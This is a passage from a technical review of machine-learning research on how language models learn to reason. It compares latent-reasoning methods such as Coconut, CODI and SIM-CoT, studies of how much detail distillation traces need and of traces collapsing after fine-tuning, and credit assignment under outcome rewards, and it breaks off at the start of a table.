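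| Digits in each factor | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only training | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Stepwise internalisation | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Full written trace | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On nine-digit problems, the internalised model answered about 11 times as fast as the model that wrote its steps. The written trace had 20 times as many tokens as the network has layers, so the internalised model can't be replaying it one token per layer and must do much of the work in parallel. At 11 digits, the model could no longer internalise the whole trace. A version that still wrote part of the trace got over 70% right and was four times as fast as one that wrote all of it.

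Internalisation worked less well on school mathematics. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, reached 51% on GSM8K after internalisation, compared with 38% for answer-only training and 68% with written traces. This was the best result at the time for a model that wrote no steps, and GPT-4 scored 44% when told to answer directly. But Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, gained very little, reaching 31% after internalisation, compared with 28% for answer-only training and 74% with traces. Multiplication is presumably easier to internalise because every problem of a given size needs the same operations in the same order, whereas each word problem needs its own plan.

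### What the internalised network stores

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examines what internalisation changes inside a very small network, with two layers and four attention heads per layer. After stepwise internalisation, the network multiplied four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. When trained only on answers, the same network got about 1% of the products right, and a 12-layer version did no better. Both answer-only models got about 80% of the individual digits right, so they had learned part of the task.

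Write the factors' digits as $a_0,a_1,\dots$ and $b_0,b_1,\dots$, starting from the ones. Long multiplication computes a running value for each digit of the answer,

$$\hat c_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j+r_{k-1},$$

where $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the previous digit. The last digit of $\hat c_k$ goes into the answer and the rest is the next carry. For $12\times34$ the running values are 8, then $2\times3+1\times4=10$, then $1\times3+1=4$, which gives 408. The middle digits of a long product are the hardest, because they combine many pairwise products with a carry that depends on all the earlier ones.

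In the internalised network, each first-layer attention head attends to one digit from each factor and stores a representation of their product at the current position. For each digit of the answer, second-layer heads attend to the positions that hold the relevant products and combine them. Bai and colleagues could recover $\hat c_k$ from the second layer with a weighted sum, but the same readout was much less accurate on the answer-only network. They also found that the internalised network represents the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other.

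The model trained only on answers quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest, then the third-lowest, and then stopped improving. The remaining errors still produced gradients, but these did not teach it to compute the products it needed.

Bai and colleagues repaired the two-layer network with a small change. They attached a weighted-sum readout to two second-layer heads and penalized any difference between its output and the correct $\hat c_k$. The network then reached 99% accuracy without training on any written traces. The paper describes this as learning without chain-of-thought supervision, which is true of the training text. But the training data still contained the correct intermediate result for every digit, so the penalty is closer to training the activations to match a trace than to answer-only training.

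A reply, *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (March 2026), attributes the difficulty to the layout of the problem. Digits that interact are far apart only because the model reads them in a line. On a two-dimensional grid of digit products, each step of long multiplication needs only nearby cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. This is a fair criticism of the idea that multiplication is inherently hard for neural networks, but whoever designs the grid has already worked out which digits to pair, which the network in Bai and colleagues' study had to learn.

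### Vectors in place of words

An internalised model has to fit all of its steps into one pass per answer token. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, which adds passes by feeding the last layer's output vector back in as the next input. Training proceeds in stages, as in stepwise internalisation. At stage $k$, $kc$ of these vectors replace the first $k$ written steps, with $c=2$ for GSM8K. The loss covers only the remaining text, so the vectors are trained only to help predict the later steps and the answer.

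Hao and colleagues tested the vectors and the staged traces separately on GPT-2. They used GSM8K and also ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require finding a path through statements of the form "every A is a B".

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full written trace | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Vectors without staged traces | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Staged traces without vectors | 21.6% | 95.5% |
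| Both (Coconut) | 34.1% | 97.0% |

They attribute the ProsQA result to a kind of parallel search. When they stopped the model after one or two vectors and made it continue in words, it spread its probability over several possible next steps. In their example, the most likely step after one vector had a probability of 0.33, but after two vectors the model preferred a different branch, with a probability of 0.87. Parallel search may well describe what the vectors do, but it explains little of the accuracy. Leaving out the vectors lowered accuracy on ProsQA by 1.5 points, while leaving out the staged traces lowered it by 21. On GSM8K the model needed both.

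CODI, from Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, avoids the stages. One model plays two roles during training. As the teacher, it learns to write the trace and the answer. As the student, it produces six vectors and then the answer. An extra loss compares the two roles at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:",

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\left|h^l_{\mathrm{teacher}}-h^l_{\mathrm{student}}\right|,$$

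where $M$ is the number of layers and only the student's side receives gradients. By the time the teacher reaches the colon it has read the whole trace, so its activations there reflect everything the trace contributed. Shen and colleagues removed the final step from the teacher's traces, because that step states the answer and the teacher could simply copy it. Leaving it in reduced accuracy from 43.7% to 31.7%.

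With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8K, close to the 44.1% for written traces. With the newer Llama 3.2 1B, it scored 55.6%, compared with 61.6% for written traces and 30.9% for answer-only training. Stepwise internalisation scored only 19.0% on that model, which is worse than answer-only training.

Another of their tests shows that little carries over from written to unwritten reasoning by itself. Without the comparison at the colon, the GPT-2 model still learned to write good traces, but its accuracy with vectors fell to 24.5%. Shen and colleagues conclude that it treated written and vector reasoning as separate tasks. With the comparison, practice at writing traces did help. A student that copied a separate, fixed teacher reached 27.1%, or 42.2% if it also learned to write traces itself.

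### Supervising each hidden step

*SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classifies these designs by how closely the training signal follows the steps. It describes Coconut as supervising the answer, CODI as supervising the whole trajectory, and its own method as supervising each step. The labels are a little rough, since Coconut's early stages also train on the written steps that remain, and CODI compares the two roles at only one position. But neither design specifies which vector should hold which step.

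SIM-CoT adds a second network during training, the decoder. It receives the $k$-th vector, $z_k$, and has to write out the $k$-th step, whose tokens are $y_{k,1},y_{k,2},\dots$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{step}}=-\sum_k\sum_t\log p_\phi(y_{k,t}\mid z_k,\,y_{k,<t}).$$

The decoder can succeed only if $z_k$ contains the step, and the gradients push the main model to put it there. The decoder is used only during training, so it adds no time to answering.

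Wei and colleagues designed the decoder to fix a failure they had seen in Coconut. Coconut's accuracy generally rose as they added latent vectors, but fell to 12.5% when they added the fifth. The failed model's vectors had become nearly identical. When the researchers translated them into their closest vocabulary tokens, they found mostly numbers and hardly any operators such as + or −. With the decoder, training stayed stable at 8 and 16 latent vectors.

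The table gives GSM8K accuracy with and without the decoder.

| Model | Latent method | Without | With | Written trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 36.6% | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 42.0% | 42.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Coconut | 33.2% | 42.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CODI | 52.7% | 56.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CODI | 60.8% | 62.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CODI | 61.1% | 64.1% | 71.7% |

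Finer supervision adds 8 to 9 points to Coconut and 0.6 to 3.4 to CODI, which already had a stronger signal. On the larger models, written traces still lead by 8 to 9 points. On three other sets of arithmetic problems, the 8B model with CODI and the decoder averaged 65.2%, slightly above the 62.6% for written traces. All of these problems are short, though, and the traces are bare equations such as $6\times4=24$, about 25 tokens in total.

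### Learning from questions and answers alone

All the methods so far used correct intermediate results in training. Two studies from 2025 trained models from scratch without such results, on questions that require combining facts. Suppose Ann's teacher is Bob and Bob's employer is Carol. A two-hop question asks for the employer of Ann's teacher, and the model has to answer "Carol" without writing "Bob".

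Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, used invented facts of this kind, so that they could control exactly what the model had seen. Some facts appeared both alone and inside two-hop training questions. Others appeared only alone. Learning went through three stages:

- The model memorised the facts and the training questions but could not answer new questions.
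- It began to answer new combinations of facts that it had met inside other questions.
- Much later, it also answered questions whose first hop was a fact it had seen only alone.

In a stricter test, Ye and colleagues never used certain facts as the second hop in training questions. The model then failed on test questions that needed those facts as the second hop, although it could use them as the first. So a model that knows Bob is Ann's teacher and knows who employs Bob may still be unable to name the employer of Ann's teacher, unless it has practised using the fact about Bob's employer as a second hop. The model reached the last stage when 80% of the facts appeared inside questions, but not when 50% or 30% did.

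The model also reached the second stage when trained only on two-hop questions and answers, without single facts, although it took longer. This is surprising because gradient training makes no progress on parity from answers alone. A likely explanation is that two-hop answers, unlike parity answers, indirectly reveal the intermediate result, which is the hidden entity. If Ann's teacher and Dan's neighbour are both Bob, every further question about the two has the same answer, so a learner can discover that they are interchangeable. Consistent with this, Ye and colleagues found that as accuracy on new questions rose, the vectors for different routes to the same entity moved closer together in the middle layers.

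*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more training data a model needs for longer chains. The paper's larger data set had 500 people and 20 relations, and the training data always included every individual fact. The model learned two-hop questions from 20,000 examples. It needed 200,000 examples for three hops and 2 million for four, out of 16 million possible questions. With 1 million, its accuracy on four hops was only 6%. The model needed more examples because longer chains allow more combinations of relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, 20,000 four-hop questions were enough.

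Starting with easier questions cut the number of four-hop questions needed in training from 2 million to 100,000. Training began with two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones. Mixing the same kinds of questions together from the start still required 2 million four-hop questions.

Inside the trained network, successive layers looked up one person after another. Yao and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of relations, the number of layers $L$ has to grow with the number of hops $k$:

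$$L\ge\frac{k}{8pdH},$$

where $p$ is the number of bits of precision, $d$ the width of the vectors and $H$ the number of attention heads. For their own model at 16 bits, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the theorem requires no more than a single layer for anything up to a million hops. The layer-by-layer lookup is better evidence that depth matters in practice. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reaches the same view and calls depth the main bottleneck for implicit reasoning.

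### Do unwritten answers follow the steps?

A model can give the right answer without having computed the steps. In *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, Yu (2024) looked for these steps in chains of small sums ($E=8$, $D=E-5$, $C=D+2$ and so on) that ended with a question about $A$. He compared the Mistral model that Deng and colleagues had trained to internalise the steps with Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model that he only prompted to answer directly. For each layer, he trained a classifier to predict the intermediate values from the vector at the last token of the prompt.

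In the internalised model, the values appeared in successive layers, but on five-step problems it ran out of layers before finishing. In Qwen, the classifier could read the first and last values but hardly any in between. Yet Qwen solved 65% of the five-step problems, while the internalised model solved only 5%. Yu concludes that a model told to answer directly probably relies on experience instead of working through the steps.

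Yu may have applied his classifier in the wrong place, though. When the lines come in order, a model can calculate each variable as it reads the line, so by the last token it needs only the final variable's value. Bai and colleagues' network stored its digit products at earlier positions in this way. Yu's second experiment is consistent with this explanation. When he reversed the lines, so that $A=B-1$ came before $B$ had a value, Qwen's accuracy on five steps fell from 65% to 15%, and the internalised model's accuracy on three steps fell from 78% to 14%. Models that wrote out their steps stayed near 100% in either order. Guessing from experience could also depend on the order of the lines, so the experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right, but it does show that neither model had an unwritten method as general as the written one.

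Finding an intermediate value inside a model is weak evidence too. Shen and colleagues translated CODI's vectors into words and found the correct intermediate results for 97% of one-step problems and 75% of three-step problems, but they counted only problems that the model had solved. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, a readout could identify the hidden entity 92% of the time during the memorisation stage, when the model did not use that information and could not yet answer new questions.

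Changing the vector is a better test. Ye and colleagues moved the vector for the hidden entity from one question into another and checked whether the answer changed to match. The swap worked mainly in the middle layers, and almost never during memorisation. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies the same causal question for the latent steps of Coconut and CODI, in models of up to 4 billion parameters.

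### Do the successful methods depend on written traces?

On GSM8K, every method discussed here that came close to the accuracy of written reasoning was trained on written traces. When Hao and colleagues removed the staged traces from Coconut's training, it did no better than a model trained only on answers, and they concluded that a model still needs guidance to learn latent reasoning.

Other results depend less on written traces. Ye and colleagues and Yao and colleagues used no traces at all, and Bai and colleagues replaced the trace with a penalty on one internal value. In their paper on internalisation, Deng and colleagues cite two other exceptions, both in multiplication. A 2-billion-parameter model reached 90% accuracy on five-digit products without writing steps, and a GPT-2 Small model learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits. In both cases, the training data mixed shorter multiplications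 with longer ones.

In each of these exceptions, the model has another way to learn the intermediate results. It can learn parts of a longer calculation from short multiplications and two-hop questions. Bai and colleagues' penalty supplies the intermediate value directly, and in Ye and colleagues' data, the hidden entity leaves a pattern in the answers. It is therefore more accurate to say that implicit methods need data from which a model can learn the pieces separately, not necessarily written traces. Traces are the most general source of such data, because someone can usually write out the solution to a word problem, but the problem rarely comes with a graded series of easier versions.

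A newer design, described in *Learning to Refine Hidden States for Reliable LLM Reasoning*, may be another exception. The model adjusts its hidden state up to three times before it answers. Training rewards each adjustment by how much it raises the probability of the target output, minus a small penalty for the extra computation. Calculating this reward doesn't require any written steps. But the main experiments use Gemma 2B, which, like any pretrained model, had probably already been trained on many worked solutions. The same is true of the GPT-2 models in the Coconut and CODI experiments.

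Only training from scratch can rule that out, and Yao and colleagues' set-up would allow a direct test. One model would learn four-hop questions through a series of questions ordered from easy to hard. Another would train on the same number of four-hop questions, with traces that are gradually removed. Traces would be helpful but not necessary if the first model did as well as the second at every chain length, whereas if it fell behind as the chains grew, traces would provide something that easier questions cannot replace.

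## How much detail should a training trace contain?

Unlike parity, which has one natural trace, most real questions have many. Developers usually train a language model on worked solutions by collecting traces from a stronger model, the teacher, and having a smaller model, the student, imitate them. The teacher's traces may be a few lines long or run to many pages and include wrong turns. Long traces are expensive to train on, so it is useful to know how much of a trace the student needs.

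### Traces that stop too early

In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) trained a web agent, a model that operates websites by clicking and typing. The teacher, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, attempted 3,000 tasks on six sites, including a shop, a forum and an online map. Gemini then judged the attempts, and the 2,322 that passed became training data. At each step of a task, the student, an open 9-billion-parameter model called Qwen3.5-9B, had to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and then its action.

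The reasoning before each action averaged about 1,000 characters. Lù and Reddy also trained students on the same runs with the reasoning removed, or with each block of reasoning cut to 500 or 250 characters. The table shows how many of 381 test tasks each student completed on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks.

| Training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 31.0% |
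| Full traces | 41.5% |
| No traces | 33.6% |
| Traces cut to 500 characters | 31.0% |
| Traces cut to 250 characters | 26.8% |

Without traces, the student kept only a quarter of the gain it made with full traces, and with cut traces it kept none. It solved ten fewer tasks with traces cut to 500 characters than with no traces, a gap that could easily be chance. With traces cut to 250 characters, it solved 26 fewer than with no traces and 16 fewer than the original model, which is less likely to be chance. The clearest difference is that the student solved at least 40 more tasks with full traces than with either kind of cut trace.

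Lù and Reddy suggest that a student trained on truncated traces learns to write reasoning that breaks off mid-thought, and that this may be worse than learning to act without reasoning. The imitation loss covers every token of the response, so the student learns to stop reasoning after about 500 characters, whether or not it has reached a decision.

The cut also removes the most useful part of the trace, the steps just before the action. Suppose a trace for the parity of 32 hidden bits keeps only the first 16 running products. The answer is then the last written product times the 16 remaining bits, which the learner has not identified. Finding them is another parity problem with no partial credit. A student trained on cut traces therefore faces much the same difficulty as one trained without traces, and it also spends training on text that doesn't reach the answer. Keeping the last 500 characters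 of each block instead of the first would help show which of the two problems does more harm, but Lù and Reddy did not try this.

In another comparison, Lù and Reddy let the teacher reason for longer before each action and trained a student on the results. The student completed only 24.4% of the tasks, even though the written traces were no longer than before and there were nearly as many examples. Lù and Reddy suspect that the teacher reasoned more out of view and then wrote down a summary. If so, a trace can read as complete and still leave out the steps a student needs.

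### Traces with a gap in the middle

Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, reached a more encouraging conclusion about shortening. They split long traces into steps at the blank lines between paragraphs and deleted steps from the middle. One of their data sets, s1K-1.1, has 1,000 difficult questions with traces averaging 234 steps. They kept the first 100 and last 100 steps of each trace, so traces of 200 steps or fewer stayed whole, and this removed about 20% of the tokens overall. For comparison, they also kept the same number of steps from only the beginning or only the end.

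The table gives average accuracy on competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). Hwang and colleagues used 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, a larger data set.

| Student and training data | Full trace | Beginning only | End only | Both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, s1K-1.1 | 73.5% | 73.7% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
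| Qwen3-8B, s1K-1.1 | 63.9% | 61.0% | 57.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, OpenThoughts3 | 65.8% | 62.2% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, OpenThoughts3 | 59.0% | 58.2% | 52.7% | 60.0% |

Students trained on only the beginning and end of each trace did slightly better than students trained on full traces. I would not read much into the gain, because for the 32B model nearly all of it comes from AIME, where it amounts to little more than one of 30 problems. But the four rows together are good evidence that removing the middle does no harm.

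The choice of which steps to remove affects accuracy. When Hwang and colleagues kept the same amount of text but chose the steps at random, accuracy on s1K-1.1 was 2.6 points lower than with full traces for the 32B model and 5.7 points lower for the 8B model. Parity would suggest the opposite result, because random deletion leaves many small gaps, which are easier to bridge in a list of running products than one large gap. A likely explanation is that removing a large block from the middle of these traces often removes little necessary reasoning, since much of the middle consists of attempts that the teacher later gives up. Random deletion also removes parts of the set-up and the final derivation.

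Hwang and colleagues had three language models label samples of the steps, and the labels partly support this. Planning was common in the early steps, and conclusions were common in the late ones. Backtracking was more common in the middle than at either end, at 13% to 14% of steps. The middle also had the most deduction (54% of steps in s1K-1.1), so it is hardly filler, though the labels do not show how much of that deduction the final answer depended on.

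### Short questions and small students

In a third study, the amount of detail made little difference. Libon, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, asked whether groups of users could pool their chatbot conversations to train a model of their own. The teacher was Llama 3 70B and the student was T5-base, a much older and smaller model. They used three sets of multiple-choice questions and one set of true-or-false questions to compare detailed traces, minimal traces, and summaries written by two models.

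Traces of some kind clearly helped on two of the four sets, which test common sense and elementary science, but made almost no difference on the algebra problems or the true-or-false questions. More detail brought no consistent gain on any combination of the sets. Libon and colleagues suggest that once a student has a minimum of reasoning to learn from, further detail neither helps nor hurts.

A simpler reason may be their training method, Distilling Step-by-Step. In its original form, the student learns to produce the answer and the trace as two separate outputs, so it can answer without writing the trace first. The trace helps train the student but never serves as its working memory, so the amount of detail would probably matter less.

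These results are compatible if one looks at what each shortened trace left out.

| | Web agent | Competition problems | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 9 billion parameters | 4 to 32 billion | T5-base |
| Full trace | About 1,000 characters per action | Often hundreds of paragraphs | A detailed explanation |
| Shortened trace | Breaks off before the conclusion | Lacks middle paragraphs | Brief but complete |
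| Effect of shortening | 10 to 15 points worse | 0.6 to 1.7 points better | No clear trend |

Of these three ways to shorten a trace, only removing the conclusion seriously hurt performance. The web-agent traces also contained less that could be cut, because Lù and Reddy had set the teacher to reason briefly. Hwang and colleagues' traces were long enough to contain detours, and their student models were strong enough to fill in a missing middle. But keeping the conclusion was not always enough, since Qwen3-8B lost about 7 points on s1K-1.1 when its traces kept only the end. Removing the middle helped weaker base models little or not at all, although with the larger data set it began to help at a lower level of ability.

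This explanation is still a guess, since the studies differ in almost every respect, but it would be easy to test. If it is right, a student trained on Lù and Reddy's data with the middle of each block removed, and the first and last sentences kept, should do much better than with a cut of the same size at the end.

### Fine-tuning a model that already reasons

The students discussed so far were learning to reason from traces. A developer may instead start with a model that already writes long traces and fine-tune it on ordinary questions and responses, which have none. This can accidentally make the model stop writing traces, which is the intended effect of the gradual step removal described earlier.

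In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) measured this in four open reasoning models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on chemistry questions. They called a trace valid if it was complete, not empty, and separable from the answer by a program. This tests only form, so a valid trace can be nonsense. They measured the share of responses with a valid trace, the accuracy of those responses, and the accuracy of all responses.

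On new chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped producing valid traces while their accuracy kept rising, to between 50% and 57%. Checking only the answers would not have revealed this change. However, the training responses included an explanation outside the thinking section, before the final answer. The models may have moved their written reasoning there, so the loss of valid traces does not show that they had begun to reason implicitly.

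The damage spread to tasks outside chemistry. On school mathematics problems from GSM8K, Qwen3-8B wrote a valid trace only 60% of the time. It was right on 98% of the problems where it wrote one. Its overall accuracy was 80%, so it was right on only about 53% of the others. Some of those may have been harder, but the simplest explanation is that the model could still reason well and had become less likely to do so.

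The format of training examples without a trace had a surprisingly large effect. These examples can either contain an empty thinking section or omit the section. When the section was omitted, Llama-R1-8B kept none of its valid traces in chemistry and 58% on GSM8K. With an empty section, it kept 71% in chemistry and 100% on GSM8K. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, did better when the section was omitted. For these two models and Olmo-3-7B, the default format was the more harmful one.

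Twist and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They kept the empty thinking section but excluded it from the loss, so that the model was not trained to leave it empty.
- They calculated the loss only on the response that follows the thinking section.
- They had another model, GPT-5-mini, write traces for the chemistry data.

For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, all three methods kept valid traces common on mathematics and code. The first two require nothing extra, but the model does not always learn the new subject as well with them. In chemistry, Qwen3-8B reached at most 47% with the first two, compared with 55% when trained on the written traces.

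Olmo-3-7B was the exception, because even with ordinary fine-tuning its main problem was traces that started and never properly ended. Training on GPT-5-mini's traces made this worse. Only 22% of its GSM8K responses had a valid trace afterwards, compared with 69% when the empty section was excluded from the loss. Most of the broken traces stopped before the model had reached its length limit. Twist and colleagues do not explain why good traces had this effect on only one of the four models, but their results show that complete traces from a capable teacher do not work for every model.

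### Does the teacher suit the student?

The best evidence on this question comes from *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* by Li, Yue and colleagues (2025). They trained ten student models, from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One comparison used long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, which checks and revises its work as it goes, and short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is the same size but writes more direct solutions. Another compared solutions from a large teacher (72 billion parameters) with those from a small one (3 billion). The table shows the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

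| Student size | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Short traces were better for every student up to 3 billion parameters, and long traces were better for every student from 7 billion up. Among the four Llama students, the advantage shifted from short to long traces in the same range. Teacher size had a weaker effect. Only the students with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer did better with the small teacher, and for one of them the difference was less than a point.

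Small students can still learn something from long traces. Training the 3B student on one long trace for every four short ones raised its score to 45.9, higher than training on either kind alone. A 1.5B model that specialises in mathematics lost much less from long traces than the general model of the same size. Li and colleagues therefore suspect that small students lack knowledge of the subject, in which case size itself may not be the obstacle.

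This is compatible with Hwang and colleagues' finding that shortening traces helps strong models more than weak ones, because the two studies used different kinds of short trace. Hwang and colleagues' shortened traces omit steps that the student has to be able to fill in, whereas Li and colleagues' short traces are complete solutions by a teacher that took fewer detours. A weak student needs a trace that is both short and complete, and deleting parts of a long trace does not produce one.

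In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave traces from several frontier models to other models as context, without any training. The weaker recipient models made less use of the sparsest traces.

The style of a trace may matter as well as its length. *TraceForge* (Wang, October 2026) took 5,000 examples of coding work by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, kept the questions and answers, and replaced the traces with ones from a generator trained to imitate Qwen, the student's model family. The student's accuracy rose from 64.6% to 68.3% on HumanEval+ and from 52.4% to 59.5% on MBPP+, two sets of programming problems.

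The MBPP+ result looks fairly solid, since the student did better with the new traces at all five points where Wang tested it. The 3.7-point gain on HumanEval+ looks less reliable, because there was only one training run for each set of traces, and accuracy in the run with the original traces went from 66% to 34% and back to 65%. The generator was also given the answer before it wrote the trace, so its traces may differ from the originals in directness as well as style.

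Traces in a style familiar to the student are not enough for high accuracy. When Wang took both traces and answers from Qwen3.8-Max, a large model from the student's own family, accuracy was only 47.0% and 24.6%. Wang attributes this to the weaker teacher.

Hwang and colleagues' compression results fit the idea that wording matters. They had other language models paraphrase the traces at about half the length while keeping every essential step. The 32B student's average accuracy fell from 73.5% to 60.1% when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the paraphrases, and to 49.6% when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Deleting whole paragraphs from the middle of the traces had done no harm. The original traces were not in the student's style either, so a mismatch in style between teacher and student cannot fully explain the drop. The paraphrases may have left out small steps that the student needed, or they may have been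 harder to imitate for some other reason.

How well a trace suits the student model seems to matter more than how much detail it contains. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the same long traces lowered one student's score by 7 points and raised another's by 14.

### Do the steps have to mean anything?

A more radical possibility is that the student benefits from having a trace but not from what the steps mean. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this with mazes, where a program can check every step. They trained models with 0.5 billion parameters from scratch to find a path through a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The traces came from A\*, a classic search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells it has reached and always continues from the one with the lowest value of

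$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of moves from the start to cell $n$ and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the number still to go, calculated as if there were no walls. The trace has a line for every cell that A\* adds to its list or finishes with. If the start is at (1, 1) and the goal at (4, 1), for example, the line "create 2 1 c1 c2" records that cell (2, 1) is one move from the start and an estimated two from the goal.

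Models trained on correct traces found paths through mazes much more reliably than models trained on the solutions alone, but they often wrote an invalid trace before a correct path. Valmeekam and colleagues then swapped the traces between mazes, so that each maze came with a record of the search through a different one. Models trained on this data did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and better on kinds of maze they had not seen in training. Trace length also had little to do with how hard a maze was to solve.

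This seriously challenges the usual account of why traces help. Under the CoT information measure discussed earlier, traces unrelated to the answers should add nothing. *Position* (2025), an essay against treating traces as thoughts, suggests that the student may only need a consistent pattern in the training data to fit. Extra tokens also give a model more forward passes before it answers, whatever the tokens are, and the measure does not count that benefit.

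The best reply is that mazes are unusual because their answers are themselves lists of moves, so a model writes out intermediate results even if its trace is worthless. The answer to a parity problem is a single token, and without the correct products, Kim and Suzuki's model never did better than guessing, even with room to compute them. In He and colleagues' experiments on running products in finite groups, erasing the trace before the answer reduced accuracy to chance. The maze results therefore show that meaningful steps are sometimes unnecessary, not that they are useless in general.

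For pretrained models that reason in words, the evidence is thinner. Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, divided a million mathematics traces into steps and added a short conclusion after each one. This raised an 8B model's average score on seven benchmarks from 71.0 to 73.6. In a control run that replaced every word of the conclusions with a meaningless filler token, the score was 72.2. Filler therefore produced a little under half of the gain, and the conclusions' content apparently produced the rest. But over nine tenths of the difference between 72.2 and 73.6 comes from three competition problems, two from AIME and one from a similar contest. The traces also kept all their original steps, so the control tested only the added conclusions.

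The experiments on shortening don't settle whether students depend on a trace's meaning or on its consistent pattern. Cutting a web-agent trace in mid-sentence destroys both, so the damage fits both accounts. Paraphrasing was meant to preserve the meaning but still did great harm, which favours the pattern account. But traces that jump from beginning to end also break the pattern, and students learned from them without difficulty. The missing experiment would repeat Valmeekam and colleagues' swap on a pretrained student, using worked solutions in ordinary language and answers too short to contain any working.

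## What can rewards teach when the steps are visible, and when they are not?

Imitation provides a target for every token of a trace, while an outcome reward provides only one number for the whole response. Working out which steps contributed to that number is called the credit assignment problem. Written steps can be rewarded separately, but a reward based only on the answer may still provide almost no information about them.

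### One score for a whole response

Because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, it reinforces wrong steps in successful responses and suppresses correct steps in failed ones. This can still work over many responses, because a step that helps will appear more often in the successful ones. However, *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the model needs more samples and may learn faulty steps that happen to end in correct answers.

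A reward can teach even less when there is no trace. Reinforcement learning finds good steps by trying different ones and comparing the results. A language model varies its behaviour by sampling tokens, but it computes the same activations every time for a given text. Two attempts at a bare answer can therefore differ in the answer but not in the hidden steps before it. The reward can only make that answer more or less likely, and the hidden steps change only indirectly, through the gradient. Parity has only two possible answers, so learning that one is wrong reveals the other. An outcome reward therefore carries the same information as an answer-only example, and all the difficulties of learning parity from answers remain.

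Latent reasoning has the same problem unless the designer adds random variation to the vectors or scores the internal steps. The hidden-state refinement method described earlier scores the internal steps.

### When does a correct step stand out?

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, work out when an outcome reward can pick out the correct steps of a written trace. Their model already has a fixed set of skills, and at each step it chooses one of them to produce the next token. A program checks only the final result, and training makes the choices in successful responses more likely. For any choice at any step, they define the task-advantage ratio

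$$\rho=\frac{\Pr(\text{success}\mid\text{the model makes this choice})}{\Pr(\text{success}\mid\text{it makes another choice})}.$$

Training reinforces the choice if the ratio is above 1 and suppresses it if the ratio is below 1. The expected change in the choice's score is proportional to

$$\Pr(\text{choice}\mid\text{success})\,\bigl(1-\Pr(\text{choice})\bigr)\,\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{\rho}\Bigr),$$

which equals the choice's share of successful responses minus its share of all responses.

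In their smallest example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more tokens, each a 1 or a 2. The checker accepts 1, 1 for either prompt. It also accepts 2, 2, but only if the prompt was 1. Always writing 1 is therefore the correct method, while always writing 2 succeeds half the time. The model ignores the prompt and writes 1 with the same probability $p$ at both steps.

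Suppose $p=0.6$. If the model starts with a 1, it succeeds when the next token is also 1, which has probability 0.6. If it starts with a 2, it needs another 2 (probability 0.4) and the right prompt (probability 0.5), so it succeeds with probability 0.2. The ratio of the first success probability to the second is $0.6/0.2=3$. In general the ratio is $2p/(1-p)$, so it is below 1 for a weaker starting model with $p<1/3$.

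| | Start at $p=0.6$ | Start at $p=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
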